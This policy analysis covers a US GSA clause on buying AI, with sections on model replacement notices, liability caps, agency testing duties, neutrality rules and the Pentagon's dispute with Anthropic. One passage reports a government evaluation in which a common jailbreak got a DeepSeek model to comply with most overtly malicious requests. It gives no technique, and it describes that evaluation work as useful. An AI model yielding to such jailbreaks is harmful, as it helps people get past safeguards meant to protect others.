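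For example, a supplier replaces the model behind an appeals tool on 1 March, and its next quarterly check, on 1 June, shows that the new model misses more weak cases. It tells the agency on 8 June. The supplier has kept to the rule, but the agency has used the worse tool for 14 weeks. A supplier that tests less often will also have less to report. The agency can reduce this risk by rerunning its own tests every month, which the clause allows but doesn't require.

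The rules for planned replacements are better. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside it for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

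For example, on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A reseller that took its full five business days to pass this on would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days to test the replacement. That is enough for an agency with labelled cases ready, but probably not for one that has to write them first. Zava also noticed that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals testing service on 30 November, so an agency that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them at the same time.

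### What the supplier pays when it fails

If the agency ends a contract for cause, the supplier has to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system, which the final clause caps at 25% of the affected order. An agency that spent $150,000 removing a tool it had ordered for $400,000 could recover up to $100,000.

The cap makes sense for ordinary software, because a supplier can include a known risk in its price and a small company could hardly accept an unlimited one. But it works badly for vendor-led offers, because it depends on the price. If an agency took Gemini for 47 cents and the cap applied to that price, Google's maximum liability would be about 12 cents, however much the agency had spent connecting the tool to its systems. Orders with no minimum raise a similar problem, since the agency may have committed very little when it placed the order. GSA could have set the cap at 25% of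 the order or a fixed sum, whichever was higher.

The closing rules also require the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom work when a contract ends, including fine-tuned model weights, search indexes, caches and backups, and to document the deletion. This protects confidential data, but an agency changing supplier could lose material it needs for the move if it forgets to export its work or give other instructions in writing.

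### No set test and no pass mark

The final clause doesn't name a safety test, set a minimum score, require the agency to test anything, or require an outside evaluator to approve a model before an agency uses it. Its standards depend on words such as "reasonable", "material" and "best efforts", which lawyers will have to interpret in a dispute.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving a minimum score out of the clause, because no single score would suit every tool it covers, and the agency placing the order knows what the tool is for. But GSA could have required each agency to write a test and a minimum score into its order, or to record why it hadn't, and the clause requires neither.

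Whether agencies should disclose their tests is harder to settle. Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and had no duty to show them to anyone. A secret test is harder to game, because a developer can't train its model on the answers. But a company that fails a secret test can't check whether the questions were wrong, and it may not know what to fix. The June revision required the government to give the contractor, in confidence, enough information to understand and respond to a finding of non-compliance. An agency can do that by sharing a sample of the failed questions and keeping the rest for the next test.

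The neutrality rules attracted the most criticism. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Jessica Tillipman welcomed the final text, which removed most of the neutrality language. She said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

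An executive order still tells agencies to buy only models that follow the unbiased AI principles, and contractors must still document how they test for compliance if an agency asks. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but objected to putting them in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left officials some room to pressure vendors for political reasons, though much less than the drafts had. These critics want safety tests but worry that the access those tests require also lets an administration test for opinions.

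Contractors objected more to the cost of compliance and to being held responsible for other companies. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in June but called some subcontractor duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A contractor that uses such a model may have no agreement with its developer and no way to require commitments from it. PSC (2026) also asked for a phased timetable.

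GSA partly addressed this objection. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data. A developer that only publishes model files would usually fall outside that definition. But the exemption from passing on the foreign-control rules covers only open-source components and fully open models, whose code and training data are also public. Most open-weight models don't qualify, because their developers keep the training data private.

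The prime contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause. It must make best efforts to vet its subcontractors, collect statements of compliance from them and report a material violation within 72 hours. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, said the final text had many improvements but that several areas could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

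### Testing duties for high-impact AI

The White House budget office makes agencies responsible for testing. Its memo M-25-22 leaves them a good deal of discretion over lock-in but is firmer about high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Software that predicts which disability appeals will succeed would probably qualify if officials relied on the prediction. Contracts for high-impact AI must let the agency carry out the practices listed in a companion memo, M-25-21.

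Those practices include testing before use under realistic conditions, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that can't see the source code or the model still has to test the system. It can send queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and examine the results. The GSA clause helps by giving agencies access for their own automated tests. The March draft also required contractors to supply information for the impact assessment.

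M-25-22 excludes common commercial products that contain AI, while the GSA clause now covers many of them. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, but the GSA clause doesn't. An agency that uses a chatbot for drafting may therefore have the right to test it but no obligation to do so.

M-25-21 also leaves agencies ways to avoid its requirements. It relaxes them for small, time-limited pilots, and many vendor-led purchases begin as pilots. A department's chief AI officer can waive a practice with a written reason. Agencies also do much of the classifying themselves, and an official who wants a tool quickly has a reason to conclude that it merely assists a caseworker. If caseworkers accept the tool's answer 98% of the time, it is in practice a main basis for their decisions, even if the agency has classified it as an aid.

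Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to AI already in use, and were supposed to stop using any system they couldn't bring into compliance. GAO's study, the most detailed evidence on what agencies' contracts allow, predates that deadline, so it indicates where agencies started but not whether they now comply. Better contract clauses would have let FEMA test its planning tool after the award, but they wouldn't have helped the veterans' benefits team write criteria for choosing a vendor.

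### Who in government can test a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the main American body for testing advanced models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. A contracting officer could have used that result directly, because it compared products on the same test and the difference was large.

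Results like these help an agency choose a model, but they don't show how well it will do a particular job. A disability agency can't learn from CAISI's tests whether its tool misreads handwritten medical notes. To find out, it needs its own past cases and someone who knows the right answers. It would be sensible for CAISI to test general safety once for everyone and for each agency to test its own use. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reported that on 18 March 2026 CAISI and GSA announced joint work on evaluating AI for procurement. It is a weak source for the details, because it gives the same date for the release of GSA's first draft, which had come out 12 days earlier.

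Agencies' own capacity is more doubtful, because the GSA clause gives more work to agencies that were already short of technical experts. Someone has to write benchmarks, run them through the supplier's interface, decide whether a fall in score from 92% to 89% matters, and advise a contracting officer who may never have ordered a suspension. The officers are also learning new rules, and Koses' memo tells GSA staff with questions about the new texts to try the agency's own chatbot before emailing the policy division. The chatbot may help them find a passage, but it won't help them judge whether an AI system is safe.

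Agencies can start with less expertise than this suggests. Three caseworkers could label 200 old appeals in a few weeks, which would be enough to detect a replacement model that was much worse at the agency's main task.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the largest dispute over AI terms so far, the buyer wanted fewer safeguards. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department insisted on a licence for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February, but Anthropic refused.

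President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

Department officials argued that elected leaders and military law already limit what the armed forces may do, and that a private company shouldn't add its own limits or interpret them during an operation. They also said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for weapons without human control. Their argument against company limits has some merit. A commander can't reasonably call a supplier's lawyers to ask whether a drone mission falls within the terms of service, and a company's leaders can change their minds in ways that voters can't influence.

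Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law was out of date. The government can legally buy a great deal of commercial data about people. Analysing it used to take more staff than any agency had, but AI removes that constraint, so a use can be legal mainly because it was impractical when Congress wrote the law. If the department had no plans for either use, the two limits would have barely affected it. The department could answer that it objected to a supplier having any veto, rather than to these particular limits.

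A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally go elsewhere, and few would dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. The supply-chain label went further by putting pressure on other defence contractors to drop Anthropic too. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a separate law, so the company remained shut out of defence contracts while that case went on.

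On the civilian side, GSA renewed Anthropic's government-wide discount in the autumn, while the Pentagon treated the company as a security risk. The renewal makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon's objection was mainly about the product's security, although defence systems do face different threats.

### Sales lost and products changed

The clearest example of a supplier losing business over an AI purchase condition is Anthropic, which refused to drop a safeguard. It could afford to refuse, because its sales were running at about $14 billion a year and the whole agreement was worth less than 1.5% of that. A supplier that depended on the Pentagon for half its income might well have given in. Customers' opinions also mattered, since OpenAI amended its own Pentagon agreement within days of a public backlash, though no purchasing rule required it to.

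The best example of a buyer refusing a product because it couldn't evaluate it is much smaller. A city official interviewed by Johnson and colleagues rejected a vendor that kept its model's performance secret. The vendor lost one customer, and it isn't known whether it became more open afterwards.

GSA's clause has so far had less effect than the objections to it. Between March and October, suppliers and civil society groups got GSA to drop the licence for any lawful use, most of the neutrality rules, the ban on foreign AI and the unlimited liability. Some of those terms were bad, and removing them may have made agencies safer. Still, the negotiation suggests that even a buyer as large as GSA has limited power when the leading AI companies object to the same terms.

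Security approval has had more effect on products, because a cloud supplier generally has to meet FedRAMP's published requirements before it can sell, even if that means changing its systems. The GSA clause requires no such check before the sale. It lets an agency find a problem and stop using the tool, but by then the agency has bought the product and its staff have started to rely on it, as happened with Microsoft's GCC High.

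GSA could copy the part of FedRAMP that works, for instance by asking suppliers to pass a published set of CAISI tests before they join the schedule. The cost would fall hardest on small companies, as it did with FedRAMP, and the tests would need frequent updates. A more modest option is for agencies to use the rights they already have. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, barely long enough for an agency to run a benchmark, suspend a tool that fails, and find out whether the supplier fixes the tool or gives up the order.
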